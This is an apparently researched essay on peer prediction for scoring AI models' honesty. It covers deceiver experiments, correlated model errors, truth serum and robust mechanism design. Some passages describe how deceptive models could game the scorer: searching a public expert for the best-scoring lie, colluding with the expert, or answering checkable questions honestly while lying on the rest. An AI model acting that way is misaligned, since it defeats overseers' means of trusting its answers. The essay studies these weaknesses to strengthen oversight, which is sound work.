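It is strange that the larger expert failed. Qiu and colleagues explain the advantage of weak experts with a courtroom analogy, in which the expert is a juror, the target is a defendant whose answer the juror must predict, and the source is an informant. A capable juror can work out most of the answer alone and hardly needs the informant. A weak juror has to lean on the informant, so an honest informant helps a great deal and a lying one does a lot of damage. The gap between their scores widens, and the liar is easier to spot. (Their version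 calls the defendant the participant "being evaluated", although it is the informant who receives the score.)

A small calculation shows why the larger expert might reward lies. Suppose a question has four options, honest participants always choose the right one, and two deceivers choose the same wrong one 60% of the time. The expert has all this information and can identify the deceivers.

If the expert has no idea which option is right, seeing one honest answer raises the probability it assigns to another from 25% to 100%, so *a* is 1.39. One lie does little to help it predict another, so *b* is only 0.27. An honest answer rules out one option for the deceiver, so *c* is 0.29. The honest lead is 2.20 with one deceiver out of four, 1.11 with two, and 0.03 with three. SmolLM-360M produced roughly this pattern, including the near-tie with three deceivers.

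Now suppose the expert already knows the right option. The score rewards information that is new to the expert, and honest answers provide none, so *a* and *c* are both zero. The expert still doesn't know which wrong option a deceiver will choose, and seeing another deceiver's answer helps it guess, so *b* is 0.15. The deceivers now score higher whenever there are two or more of them.

This is close to what happened with Mistral 7B, but it can't fully explain that result. An expert that knew only some of the answers would have to know about 88% of them before *b* exceeded *a* in this example. Llama 3.1 8B, which is slightly larger than Mistral 7B, gets about half of these questions right. Mistral 7B may have been able to predict Llama's honest answers without knowing the correct ones, because similar models often reason in similar ways. The deceivers' shared wording probably also contributed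 to the result.

The juror explanation is therefore plausible. If it is right, peer prediction should work best on the questions the expert is least equipped to answer, which are the ones developers most need help with. There are several reasons not to rely on this yet.

A weak juror relies heavily on everything the informant says, including the style. This widens the gap between the scores of honest and deceptive sources, but it can also magnify differences unrelated to honesty. A model of 135 million parameters is unlikely to follow a proof, and it may do little more than assign higher probability to words in Bob's answer that Alice also used. If so, its scores would still favour honest participants, without the model understanding any of the answers, as long as the honest answers overlapped more than the lies did.

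An expert too weak to make any use of the source's answer would give everyone a score of zero. SmolLM-135M was strong enough for these participants and questions, but more technical answers may require a stronger expert.

The evidence also doesn't separate model size from model family. The two smallest experts were SmolLM models, and the four larger ones were Qwen2.5 models. Something about how SmolLM was trained to write could have made it a good expert at any size. The composition tests have the same problem, since Mistral 7B and SmolLM-360M differ in much more than parameter count.

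Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing an expert by testing several models on tasks with known answers. Mistral 7B's failure shows that this is clearly necessary. But the test has to include deceivers in the proportions one is worried about, because Mistral 7B would have passed a test with one deceiver out of four.

All the experts and instructed deceivers date from 2024. The largest model in the study, Llama 3.1 405B, was used only to test whether stronger models score higher, and the largest deceiver had 27 billion parameters. The deceivers were trying to convince a reader, and their prompt neither mentioned peer prediction nor gave them a reason to make their lies match. A current model that understood the scoring rule would be a harder opponent, and a larger capability gap might then help the deceiver more than the scorer.

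### One honest participant against one deceiver

With only two participants, an expert with consistent probabilities would always produce a tie. But Qiu and colleagues report that in practice peer prediction often works well with two, and can tell the honest model from the deceptive one. Resemblance to other honest participants can't explain this, because only one of the two is honest.

The most interesting possibility is that hearing the truth helps a weak expert predict a lie more than hearing a lie helps it predict the truth. For example, someone who hears that the rolling circle turns 4 times, and why, may see at once that a deceiver will say 3, while someone who hears 3 may never think of 4. An expert with unlimited time to think would correct for this, but a small language model doesn't check that its probabilities are consistent. If this is the cause, the method has an advantage that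 doesn't depend on an honest majority. Qiu and colleagues had something like this in mind when they introduced the method with the circle puzzle.

The result could have a more mundane explanation, such as answer length. If reading any answer makes each token of another answer 1% more probable, and deceptive answers have 500 tokens while honest ones have 300, the honest participant wins by about 2 points because of length alone.

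The source's past answers, which appear in only one of the two prompts, could have a similar effect. The expert may learn more about the subject from three honest answers than from three lies, even before it reads the answer to the new question.

Another possible explanation is that the algorithm as printed compares each participant with itself. An illustration of the method by Qiu and colleagues has three participants and lists three credits for each, so one credit must come from the participant's own answer. If the runs counted these comparisons, participants with longer or stranger answers would have gained, because an answer that the expert found unlikely at first earns more credit when the expert can copy it.

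The small scores suggest that this didn't matter much. In the illustration, one answer has a log-probability of −309.0 before the expert sees any other. If the expert had copied that answer, its author would have earned about 309 points, yet the largest credit listed is 24.3. In the composition tests with Mistral 7B, the average scores for each subject range from about −3 to 9. One copied answer of similar length among four comparisons would have added about 77 to an average. Unless Qiu and colleagues rescaled the scores, either they left the self-comparisons out of those runs or the expert failed to recognise the repeated text.

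Length and past answers are still possible causes. An experimenter could test both by matching the lengths of honest and deceptive answers and by showing the expert the source's past answers in both prompts. If the honest participant still usually won, it would be much harder to argue that peer prediction needs an honest majority.

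## When honest models share an error

The predictability score can favour wrong answers even when every model is honest. Suppose ten honest models answer the rolling-circle question and all believe the circle turns 3 times. The expert initially gives 3 and 4 equal probability, but it predicts that these models will nearly always agree. After seeing the source's answer, it can predict the target's almost with certainty, so each source earns close to ln 2, or 0.69, from each target. Ten models that all believed the correct answer, 4, would earn the same score.

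The formula contains only the expert's probabilities for what participants will say, so replacing the answer key after the run would not change any score.

### What the guarantee promises

A shared error doesn't violate incentive compatibility, because honest reporting can be every participant's best strategy even when every report is wrong. Theorem 1 of Qiu and colleagues concerns only whether participants report their private answers, and it has no term for the correct answer. If the correct answer is 4 but a model believes it is 3, the mechanism requires only that it report 3. The model has no incentive to report 4, because it believes 4 is wrong and expects few of its peers to report it.

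Training on the score should then be able to undo deception but not supply knowledge the participants lack. The repair experiment fits this prediction. Qiu and colleagues note that the training that partly restored the deceptive Llama had little effect on an ordinary one.

The score may still favour correct answers on average, because a question usually has one right answer and several wrong ones. Suppose a question has four options, and the expert knows how often participants agree but not which option is right. A source then scores higher the more often its answer matches its peers'. If each participant is right 70% of the time, any two are both right on 58% of questions and both wrong on 18%, and two wrong participants choose the same option 60% of the time, then a correct answer matches a peer's answer 83% of the time and a wrong one only 36%.

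Harder questions favour correct answers less. Suppose that each participant is right only 30% of the time, and that two participants are both right on 15% of questions and both wrong on 55%. A correct answer then matches a peer's answer 50% of the time, and a wrong answer does so 47% of the time. If two wrong participants chose the same option more than 64% of the time, rather than the 60% assumed here, wrong answers would score higher than correct ones.

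### How often models make the same mistake

The 60% figure comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, versus 13% at random.

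Some of this agreement has innocent causes. Wrong options are rarely equally plausible, and an error in the answer key, like the one in the SAT, means that every model that answers correctly is marked wrong for the same answer. But when many models choose the same wrong option, their predictability scores rise, whatever the reason for their choice.

Choosing models from different developers does only a little to reduce shared errors. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs. Accuracy had a larger effect. When one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, agreement was about 5 points higher, so the mistakes that better models still make are more alike. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and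 colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A developer could therefore include near-copies in a group of participants without realising it.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent information a panel of models contains. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged 1,000 pairs of sentences. They had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. For a panel of *k* judges, the number of effective votes is

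*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

where *φ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If their errors are unrelated, *φ* is 0 and nine judges count as nine votes. If they always err together, *φ* is 1 and nine judges count as one. Kohli measured a *φ* of 0.391, which gives 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%, while independent judges would have reached about 94%.

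The study counted the label chosen by most of 100 human readers as correct, and it drew a third of its items from those on which people disagreed most. Some of the shared errors may therefore be defensible readings, but the models still departed from the human majority together.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, found a similar pattern in 174,384 votes from 28 models. The models judged factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite misconceptions. Li and Hai treat each vote as a hidden score crossing a cut-off, and estimate the correlation between different models' scores. It averaged about 0.6 for openly available models from different families. In their simplest statistical model, at that correlation, a committee whose members are each right 80% of the time would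 still be wrong about 14% of the time, however many members it had.

When Li and Hai asked one model the same question several times, the median correlation was 1.00, so the repeated answers added almost nothing. But after adjusting for ability and subject, they found no clear evidence that models from the same family shared more errors than models from different families on bad cases, such as false claims or faulty programs. This limits what Qiu and colleagues can achieve by mixing families, because different families may write differently and still make the same mistakes.

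### Whether polling can recover the truth

Shared errors would do less harm if some way of combining answers could correct for them. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of combining answers. They used five openly available models from three families, with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, and sampled each model's answer to each question 25 times at each of two levels of randomness. Three sets of 100 yes/no questions covered facts, common sense and future events. A fourth set had 35 expert questions from the test Humanity's Last Exam.

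The five rules were a majority vote, the most confident answer, a vote weighted by confidence, a vote weighted by predicted popularity, and the surprisingly popular rule. None was consistently more accurate than a single answer. On the factual questions, majority voting raised one model's accuracy from 74% to 80% but left the largest model's at 70%. On future events, every rule did about as well as a coin toss. With only 100 questions in each set, the margins of error are often 8 points or more either way, so the experiment could have missed a small gain.

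The 35 expert questions are a useful test of the surprisingly popular rule, which Prelec and his co-authors designed for cases where most people are wrong. Individual models were right on only 10% to 28% of these questions, although guessing would give 50%, so the questions must have misled them. The rule failed too, since the opposite of its answer was right 80% of the time. It needs an informed minority that foresees the majority's mistake, and there was apparently none among these models. An appendix reports large gains for the rule on this set, which contradicts both the main text and the results for individual models, which range from 8% to 29%.

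Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also found that models were better at predicting other models' answers than at judging the truth. Their forecasts of vote shares correlated strongly with the actual shares, while their confidence correlated only weakly with their accuracy. A model can therefore be a good expert in peer prediction without being able to tell which answers are true.

In a test with no correct answers, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and made them choose A, B, C or D after each one. They measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as their overall letter preferences predict and 1 when they always agree. Some pairs reached 0.35, so they must have reacted to the same meaningless text in similar ways.

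Peer prediction would reward this. If the four letters are equally common, a kappa of 0.35 means that two models choose the same letter about 51% of the time. An expert who knew that rate would give each model an average score of 0.16 per comparison. The honest factory inspectors, who were reporting something real, earned 0.0135.

The study seems to have appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML later in 2026 as *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*. Its summary there suggests treating agreement as a possible sign that a question needs extra checking, such as looking up evidence or asking a person.

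### Truth serum on language models

The Bayesian Truth Serum rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, which might help it outperform voting when the majority is wrong. Liu's *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* tested several versions on 871 code-review items judged by four language models. Every version was less accurate than a plain majority vote, by a statistically significant margin of about one percentage point. The pattern was the same on 150 questions from general tests.

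The truth serum did improve *calibration*, which is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated system gives answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are right. Each version cut the calibration error by 21% to 32% compared with majority voting. Liu attributes this to a general shrinking of the estimates, which lowers accuracy somewhat but also makes overconfident estimates less extreme. The proposed explanation for the lower accuracy is that models trained on much the same text don't have independent impressions, aren't strategic agents, and don't state their confidence as a coherent probability.

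Truth serum worked much better when errors came from models not reporting what they believed. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used it as a training reward to reduce *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. For each true/false question, they sampled several responses from one model and scored them against one another with the truth serum. After training, the model changed its answer under user pressure 4% of the time, down from 23%. Its accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%, although the reward never used the correct answers.

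Mytsyk and colleagues say their method targets the model's own belief rather than the correct answer. This helps explain why their result differs from Liu's. A sycophantic model may already have the right answer, so making it more honest also makes it more accurate, but a model that sincerely misjudges a piece of code has no better answer to report.

The sycophancy result is weaker evidence for truth serum itself. A simpler rule that also gives rarer answers a larger reward had the same effect, while two truth-serum variants without that feature did not. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the larger reward for rare answers caused the improvement. If so, the improvement had little to do with the theorem that honesty is the equilibrium with the highest reward.

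### How well the predictability score tracks correctness

These studies measured shared errors directly or tested voting and truth-serum rules that use short answers, but none tested the predictability score. Because that score also covers reasoning, two models that reach the same wrong answer through different reasoning may raise each other's scores less than two models that share a sound argument.

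Qiu and colleagues measured how closely the score tracks correctness for individual answers. They used three small Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B as participants and do not mention giving them deceptive instructions. The table gives the correlation between each method's scores and the correctness of the answers. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means no relation, and a negative value means the method tends to favour wrong answers.

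| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Consistency method | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did best with an expert of half a billion parameters and got worse as the expert grew. With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. The LLM judge improved with size, and the largest judge's scores tracked correctness better than peer prediction scores did with any expert.

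Qiu and colleagues correctly caution that correlations with a yes/no variable are systematically low, even for a score that perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, but this explains only a small part of the result. If scores follow a bell curve and half of the answers are correct, perfect separation gives a correlation of about 0.80. The effect can't account for a fall to 0.19 or turn a positive relation into a negative one.

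These figures are easier to judge when converted into the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. If correct and wrong answers are equally common and the scores of each follow a bell curve with the same spread, a correlation of 0.19 corresponds to a chance of about 61%. The chance is 41% for the expert with 7 billion parameters and 64% for the largest judge.

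The negative result may come from shared errors. An expert that already knows the right answer may give more credit for a common mistake, just as it may for a common lie. Another possible cause is that three of the four participants were Qwen2.5 models, whose answers may have helped predict each other whether or not they were right. If those models also made more mistakes than Llama did, wrong answers would have had an advantage. Repeating the test with one participant from each model family could separate these explanations.

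### Why whole subjects look better than single answers

The relation between score and accuracy is much stronger when Qiu and colleagues average the scores over whole subjects. In their test of Llama 3.1 models of three sizes, with Mistral 7B as the expert, the overall correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.50.

| Subjects | Correlation between average score and average accuracy |
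|---|---|
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) | 0.66 |
| All other subjects | 0.33 |
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

Averaging removes much of the random variation in single answers, so some improvement was expected. But a strong correlation between score and accuracy across subjects doesn't show that the score can be used to identify the right answer to any one question. Suppose models answer 90% of biology questions correctly and agree closely, but answer only half of law questions correctly and disagree more. Biology will have both higher scores and higher accuracy, even if wrong answers outscore right ones within each subject. This may be why a 7-billion-parameter expert could give a positive correlation across subjects and a negative one for single answers, although the participants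 also differed.

Qiu and colleagues report a second comparison that avoids part of this problem. For each pair of models, they looked at whether a larger lead in score on a subject went with a larger lead in accuracy. The relation was positive for every pair. This supports using the score to compare models over many questions, which is easier than choosing between two answers.

Qiu and colleagues report 123 STEM and 132 other "domains", but the dataset has only 85 subjects, so these 255 points are not all separate observations. Since 255 is three times 85, they presumably counted each subject once for each model. They don't say how many of the points belong to general knowledge, and the correlation of −0.56 may be based on only a few of them.

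Still, the score could plausibly fail on general knowledge. Models may notice a mistake as they work through a mathematical proof, while a misremembered fact may come straight from text that they have all read. Qiu and colleagues observe more generally that the method works better for reasoning than for recall. They give no cause for the negative correlation, so this explanation is a guess.

### Predictability within one model

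*Internal Coherence Maximization* applies a similar idea to the answers of a single model. Wen and others introduced it in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), and Qiu and colleagues list its connection to peer prediction as a subject for future work. The aim is to label a set of questions without any correct labels to learn from. A version for large datasets works like this:

- The model labels all the questions.
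- The algorithm resolves contradictions, for example where the model has marked two different answers to the same sum as correct.
- It splits the questions into groups, trains the model on the labels of all the groups but one, and has the trained model relabel the group left out.
- It resolves any new contradictions, repeats the process for every group, and trains the model on the updated labels.

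After several rounds, the model's labels for some questions should help predict its labels for others, much as one participant's answer to a question helps predict another's in peer prediction.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that Internal Coherence Maximization and related methods have matched training on correct labels, but that they succeed only if the pretrained model's probabilities already closely approximate the process that produced the data. These methods draw out what the model has learned, so they have no obvious way to correct a consistent mistake in it.

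A set of labels can also be coherent because it follows something other than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods of this kind on school mathematics problems after adding an irrelevant feature to the data. When the feature concerned sycophancy, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the feature was punctuation, and within 2 when it was grammatical tense. The proposed explanation is that sycophancy stands out more to a language model, so the methods are more likely to label by it instead of truth.

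This is the same problem as with the inspectors who reported dented boxes, except that it involves a single model. Using several models would avoid it only if they reacted to different features, and the random-string experiment suggests that they often react to the same ones.

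## Designing mechanisms when some participants deceive

Suppose ten factory inspectors examine the same thousand products. Five report what they see. The other five share a secret list that reorders the products, and each uses it to file their true impression of one product under another product's number. Both groups say "good" equally often, and the members of each group agree with one another equally often. Reports from different groups match only as often as they would by chance.

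Now suppose the products had really come off the line in the secret order, and the two groups had swapped roles. The scorer could have received exactly the same reports from the same people, so any rule that favours the honest group in the first case favours the deceivers in the second. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) uses this argument to explain why reports alone are not enough once fewer than half of the raters are reliable. Knowing that most products are good would expose inspectors who reversed every report, but it doesn't help here, because shuffled reports contain the right share of each answer.

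*Information Elicitation Meets Clustering* (2021) has a similarly limited goal: a way of combining answers that gives the same result whatever strategies people use, except that the labels may be swapped. In the factory, such a method would sort the products into two piles, but the owner would need outside information to know which pile was faulty.

A mechanism therefore needs some difference between honest participants and deceivers that the deceivers can't copy.

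### A limit on the number of deceivers

The designer could assume that deceivers are rare. If only two of the ten inspectors used the secret list, the scorer could favor the reports of the other eight. But even a few deceivers can weaken everyone else's incentive to report honestly, because a participant who expects some of her peers to misreport may gain by misreporting too.

Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang (*Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds*, 2021) designed payments for a crowd in which most people want to earn as much as they can, while the rest, the deceivers, don't care about the money and may collude to disrupt the system. Their simplest mechanism picks a random peer for each participant and measures how far the pair's reports depart from chance. Honest inspectors would earn 0.065, the same as under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. But the peer may be a deceiver, so even with many participants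 and questions, the guarantee allows someone to gain up to four times the share of deceivers by misreporting. If 1.6% of the crowd are deceivers, that limit is 0.064, about as much as an honest inspector's whole payment.

A second mechanism limits the damage that each deceiver can do:

- It pairs an inspector with every colleague in turn, using different products for each pair.
- It treats each pair's reports as a separate batch, so a deceptive colleague can corrupt only his own batch.
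- An algorithm that tolerates some corrupted batches estimates how honest reports are related.
- The inspector's payment depends on that estimate.

With enough products, the deceivers' effect on the payments shrinks to zero. But the proof requires that fewer than 1 in 900 participants deceive, so it doesn't cover a crowd of 900 or fewer with even one deceiver. Schoenebeck and colleagues have another mechanism for questions with a correct answer, where participants' impressions are independent once that answer is fixed. Its limit is 1 in 2,700 or lower. Both limits come from the proof for the batch algorithm, not from measurements of when the mechanisms fail, and a better algorithm would raise them.

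Qiu and colleagues hope that peer prediction for AI will have guarantees like those of *Byzantine fault tolerance*, the study of how computer systems can keep working when some of their parts send false or conflicting messages. In the classic version of the problem, where parts can't sign their messages, the working parts can reach agreement if fewer than a third of all parts are faulty. That is 300 times the share that the batch mechanism tolerates, but the task is easier because the working parts follow their instructions without a reward and only have to agree on a value. They will agree on a wrong reading if they all start with it.

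Assuming a limit on the number of deceivers makes most sense when participants deceive independently. Copies of one model may all be honest about chemistry and all deceptive about their own abilities, so the share of deceivers could change from none to all from one question to the next. Schoenebeck and colleagues' guarantee also protects only the incentives of people who respond to payment. They leave detecting and punishing deceivers to later work.

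### Checking a few answers

The factory owner could also open some boxes herself. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that she needn't open many, even if most of her inspectors are unreliable. In their model, the manager knows that at least a certain share of raters is reliable, but not which ones. The others can do anything, including collude with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave. The method finds the best items in a large collection:

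- Each rater rates a limited number of randomly assigned items.
- An algorithm estimates the missing ratings by looking for large groups of raters who rank the items alike.
- The manager rates a few random items after the raters have finished.
- The algorithm finds the raters whose estimated choices best match the manager's ratings, and combines those choices into a final selection.

The reliable raters should form one large group, because they roughly agree on which items are better. If 20% of raters are reliable, there can be at most five separate groups of that size, and the manager only has to find out which one to trust.

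The factory example shows why this takes so little checking. Suppose there are five equal groups of inspectors, one honest and four using different secret lists, each large enough for its majority vote to cancel out individual mistakes. The honest group's vote always matches what the owner finds. The vote of a group using a secret list matches 82% of the time, since most products are good whichever order they come in. The chance that such a group's vote matches on all 30 randomly chosen products is about 0.3%, so the chance that any of the four manages it is about 1%. Thirty checks are enough whether the factory makes a thousand products or a million. The owner could use fewer if she chose products on which the groups disagreed.

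Each rater must provide more ratings as the share of reliable raters falls. In the proof, the number is inversely proportional to the cube of that share, so a fall from a half to a tenth multiplies it by 125. Halving the permitted error multiplies the raters' work by 16 and the manager's by about four. Steinhardt and colleagues think the requirement for raters is probably higher than necessary.

They also found that a rater could gain influence by giving top marks to too many items. If only a tenth of the items are good, a spammer who gives top marks to a random half can outweigh an honest rater who gives top marks to only a tenth. The algorithm prevents this by limiting every rater to the same number of top choices.

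This method lets an honest minority prevail, which the predictability score can't guarantee. But it assumes that reliable raters make their mistakes independently, and language models' mistakes are often correlated. If all the honest models share a mistake, their group may still be the best match for the manager, and the method will accept the same mistake on every item she didn't check.

### Whether checks make peer prediction unnecessary

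Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that a manager who can check some answers would often do better without peer prediction.

Their objection starts from signals that participants can observe with little effort. Every student grading an essay can see its length, formatting and spelling mistakes at a glance, but these features may have little to do with the essay's quality. The inspectors who reported dented boxes relied on a signal of this kind.

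Gao and colleagues prove that a mechanism that uses only participants' reports, and isn't given the distribution of their impressions in advance, can't rule out that they would do better by all reporting a low-effort signal. The proof is another swap. If the low-effort signal has the same statistical pattern as honest impressions, participants earn the same reward whether they all report the signal or all report honestly. The signal saves them the effort of looking properly, so they are better off if they all report it.

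The alternative is to check each report with some probability, paying for agreement with a trusted evaluator if the report is checked and a fixed amount if it isn't. Suppose that inspecting a product takes effort worth 0.01, noticing a dent in its box takes none, half of the boxes are dented, and the trusted evaluator is always right. A checked report earns 1 if it matches the evaluator's finding on the same product and loses 1 if it matches the finding on a different product. An honest inspector then averages 0.108 per checked product, and one who only reports whether the box is dented averages zero. Honest inspection is worth the effort as long as the owner checks more than about 9% of reports.

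If the owner replaces the fixed payment with Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, inspectors who all report dents earn 0.5 on each unchecked product, while honest inspectors earn 0.065. The owner now has to check about 82% of reports before everyone is better off being honest. Peer prediction has made her job harder because the checks must outweigh what the inspectors gain by all reporting dents.

This example exaggerates a general result. To make honesty the best outcome for everyone, every relevant peer prediction mechanism that Gao and colleagues knew of requires at least as much checking as the fixed payment does. With a fixed payment, each participant's reward depends only on the evaluator, not on what the others do. Gao and colleagues had already used this approach for students who graded each other's work, and report that it worked well over three years in a large class.

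Mechanisms can't always guard against deception by having someone check the answers. Schoenebeck and colleagues point out that questions with known answers are costly to prepare, and that neither these questions nor trusted reviewers help when there is no accessible truth, as with matters of opinion. And developers want peer prediction mainly for questions that are too hard for them to check.

Checking the easy questions won't necessarily make a model honest about the hard ones. Gao and colleagues assume a participant uses the same strategy for everything it evaluates, but a deceptive model may be able to tell which questions its developers can check, answer those honestly, and lie about the rest. A developer could make the checks harder to predict by choosing a few hard questions at random and paying specialists to spend weeks on each, if the specialists can settle them.

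Peer prediction could also let a few checks encourage honesty among many participants. Gao and colleagues describe a scheme by de Alfaro and others that arranges students in layers. Trusted reports give the top layer a reason to be honest, and peer prediction extends that incentive to each layer below in turn. This removes the dishonest equilibria, but each student has to know which layer they are in. With AI models, a mistake shared by the top layer could spread through all the others.

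### Discounting what participants share cheaply

If the designer knows the low-effort signal, she can show it to the expert. Suppose that all the inspectors report dents and the expert has learned this habit but can't see the boxes. One report then lets it predict the next with certainty, and each inspector earns ln 2, or 0.69. If the expert can see the boxes, it already knows what every inspector will report, so they all earn zero. Honest inspectors still average 0.0135, because a dent doesn't affect what they find inside.

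Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, apply this idea to written reviews. They use a language model to predict one review from another, and also give it a synopsis of the item under review, such as a scientific paper's abstract. A reviewer earns credit only for improving on the prediction the model could make from the synopsis alone, so repeating the abstract earns no credit. They also have a language model rephrase and summarise every review before scoring, which removes much of the individual style. This could also reduce the advantage that copies of one model get from writing alike.

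In Lu and colleagues' test on reviews of ICLR submissions, human reviews scored higher on average than GPT-4's, which scored higher than GPT-3.5's. Adding the synopsis increased the penalty for the model-written reviews. Both models are old, so the ranking may not hold for current ones, but the test supports the claim that a synopsis helps to discount superficial reviews. The theory requires the language model's predictions to be close to the real probabilities, which Lu and colleagues call a strong assumption.

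Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, study workers who are supposed to label data themselves but ask a language model instead. Two workers who copy from similar models will agree closely, and ordinary peer prediction would reward them for it. In the proposed method, the employer also collects labels from language models and measures only the correlation between workers that those labels don't explain. Zhang and colleagues report that the method robustly detected this kind of cheating in real datasets.

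The same technique could backfire if the designer discounted the wrong answer. Suppose a question has four options, honest participants always choose the right one, and deceivers all choose the same wrong one. The expert knows from past answers who is deceptive but doesn't know which option is right. The table gives the honest participants' lead over the deceivers.

| What the designer shows the expert | 3 honest, 1 deceptive | 2 honest, 2 deceptive | 1 honest, 3 deceptive |
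|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.20 | 0 | −2.20 |
| The deceivers' answer, identified as a lie | 2.20 | 1.10 | 0 |
| The right answer, identified as right | 0 | −1.10 | −2.20 |

If the designer shows the expert the lie, deceivers can no longer earn anything by predicting each other. Honest participants then win at equal numbers and tie when they are outnumbered three to one. Showing the expert the truth has the opposite effect, because the expert then learns nothing new from honest answers. A well-informed expert can have the same problem even if the designer shows it nothing.

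Zhang and colleagues can safely discount the language model's labels, right or wrong, because the employer wants the workers' own judgments. A developer with an unsolved question doesn't know whether a model's usual answer is true or a common mistake. She could instead ask a model for the most convincing wrong answer and have the expert discount that, but a mistaken model might present the right answer as a wrong one.

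### Choosing the expert and the participants

An expert that reads the questions can use its own knowledge as well as the participants' reports, which may help it separate honest participants from deceivers. Qiu and colleagues tested this with one honest and one deceptive copy of a model, so neither had another participant on its side. They tried the same six models as experts and as participants.

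| Expert | Share of questions on which the honest copy scored higher, from worst to best participant model |
|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 54% to 80% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 67% to 80% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58% to 79% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44% to 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% to 81% |
| Mistral 7B | 53% to 67% |

Some small experts did well, but so did Qwen2.5-7B, and the 3-billion-parameter model from the same family sometimes did worse than chance. Choosing a weak expert is therefore not enough. An expert that passes a test on questions with known answers may still fail on questions the designer can't check.

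If the expert is small and publicly available, a capable participant could run its own copy, try hundreds of lies, and submit the one it expects to score best. These tests also didn't check for this weakness. Keeping the choice of expert secret, or changing it often, would make such a search harder. Using several experts would help only if the same lie didn't fool all of them.

The expert might also join in the deception by inflating its forecasts whenever the source is a fellow deceiver. Qiu and colleagues' reward for accurate forecasts discourages this, because an expert that exaggerates loses more on average than it gains.

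Varied participants make it harder for deceivers to rely on a common style or plan, though models from different families still share many errors. A large group also takes a lot of computation. Qiu and colleagues estimate that scoring two models of 8 billion parameters on their 37,000 questions takes 20 to 80 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 10 to 30 hours for an LLM judge to grade one model. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of participants, so going from 2 to 20 participants multiplies it by 100.

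Adding people to the group could increase its variety, and if the designer trusts certain people to be honest, she can use only their answers as targets. A model then earns nothing by helping the expert predict other deceivers' answers, however many deceivers there are. The people needn't be right or know as much as the model, as long as honest answers from the model help the expert predict theirs better than lies do.

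The drawback is that the model gains nothing by pointing out something that none of the people would notice, and it may even do better by repeating a poorly informed expert's mistake. That would bring back one of the problems with human graders. The designer would also have to make sure that the people weren't copying their answers from a language model, like the workers that Zhang and colleagues set out to catch.

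### Peer elicitation games

All of the rewards for honesty in the earlier peer prediction schemes depend on what the other participants do. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, use a score that aims to make honesty the best strategy whatever the others do. One model, the generator, answers questions. Several others, the discriminators, judge whether each answer is correct. The discriminators come from different base models, and their rewards depend on one another's verdicts:

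- The scorer divides the questions into two sets.
- For each pair of discriminators and each set, it counts how often both say "correct", both say "incorrect", or one says each.
- It multiplies the two kinds of agreement together, then subtracts the product of the two kinds of disagreement. The result is the *determinant* of the table of counts.
- It multiplies the determinants from the two sets to get the pair's reward.

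This example replaces the discriminators with the factory inspectors and the counts with probabilities. Two honest inspectors both say "good" 58% of the time and both say "bad" 10% of the time. Each of the two possible disagreements occurs 16% of the time. The determinant is 0.58 × 0.10 − 0.16 × 0.16, or about 0.032. The reward is the product of two such determinants, which are equal here, so it is about 0.001. If one inspector always says "good", both determinants are zero, and so is the reward. If she reverses a random quarter of her reports, both determinants are halved, so the reward falls to a quarter of its honest value.

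If her colleague reverses all his reports, both determinants become negative, but their product is still positive. An honest inspector therefore earns the same whether her colleague reverses his reports or is honest. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, she would lose money by being honest when her colleague reverses his.
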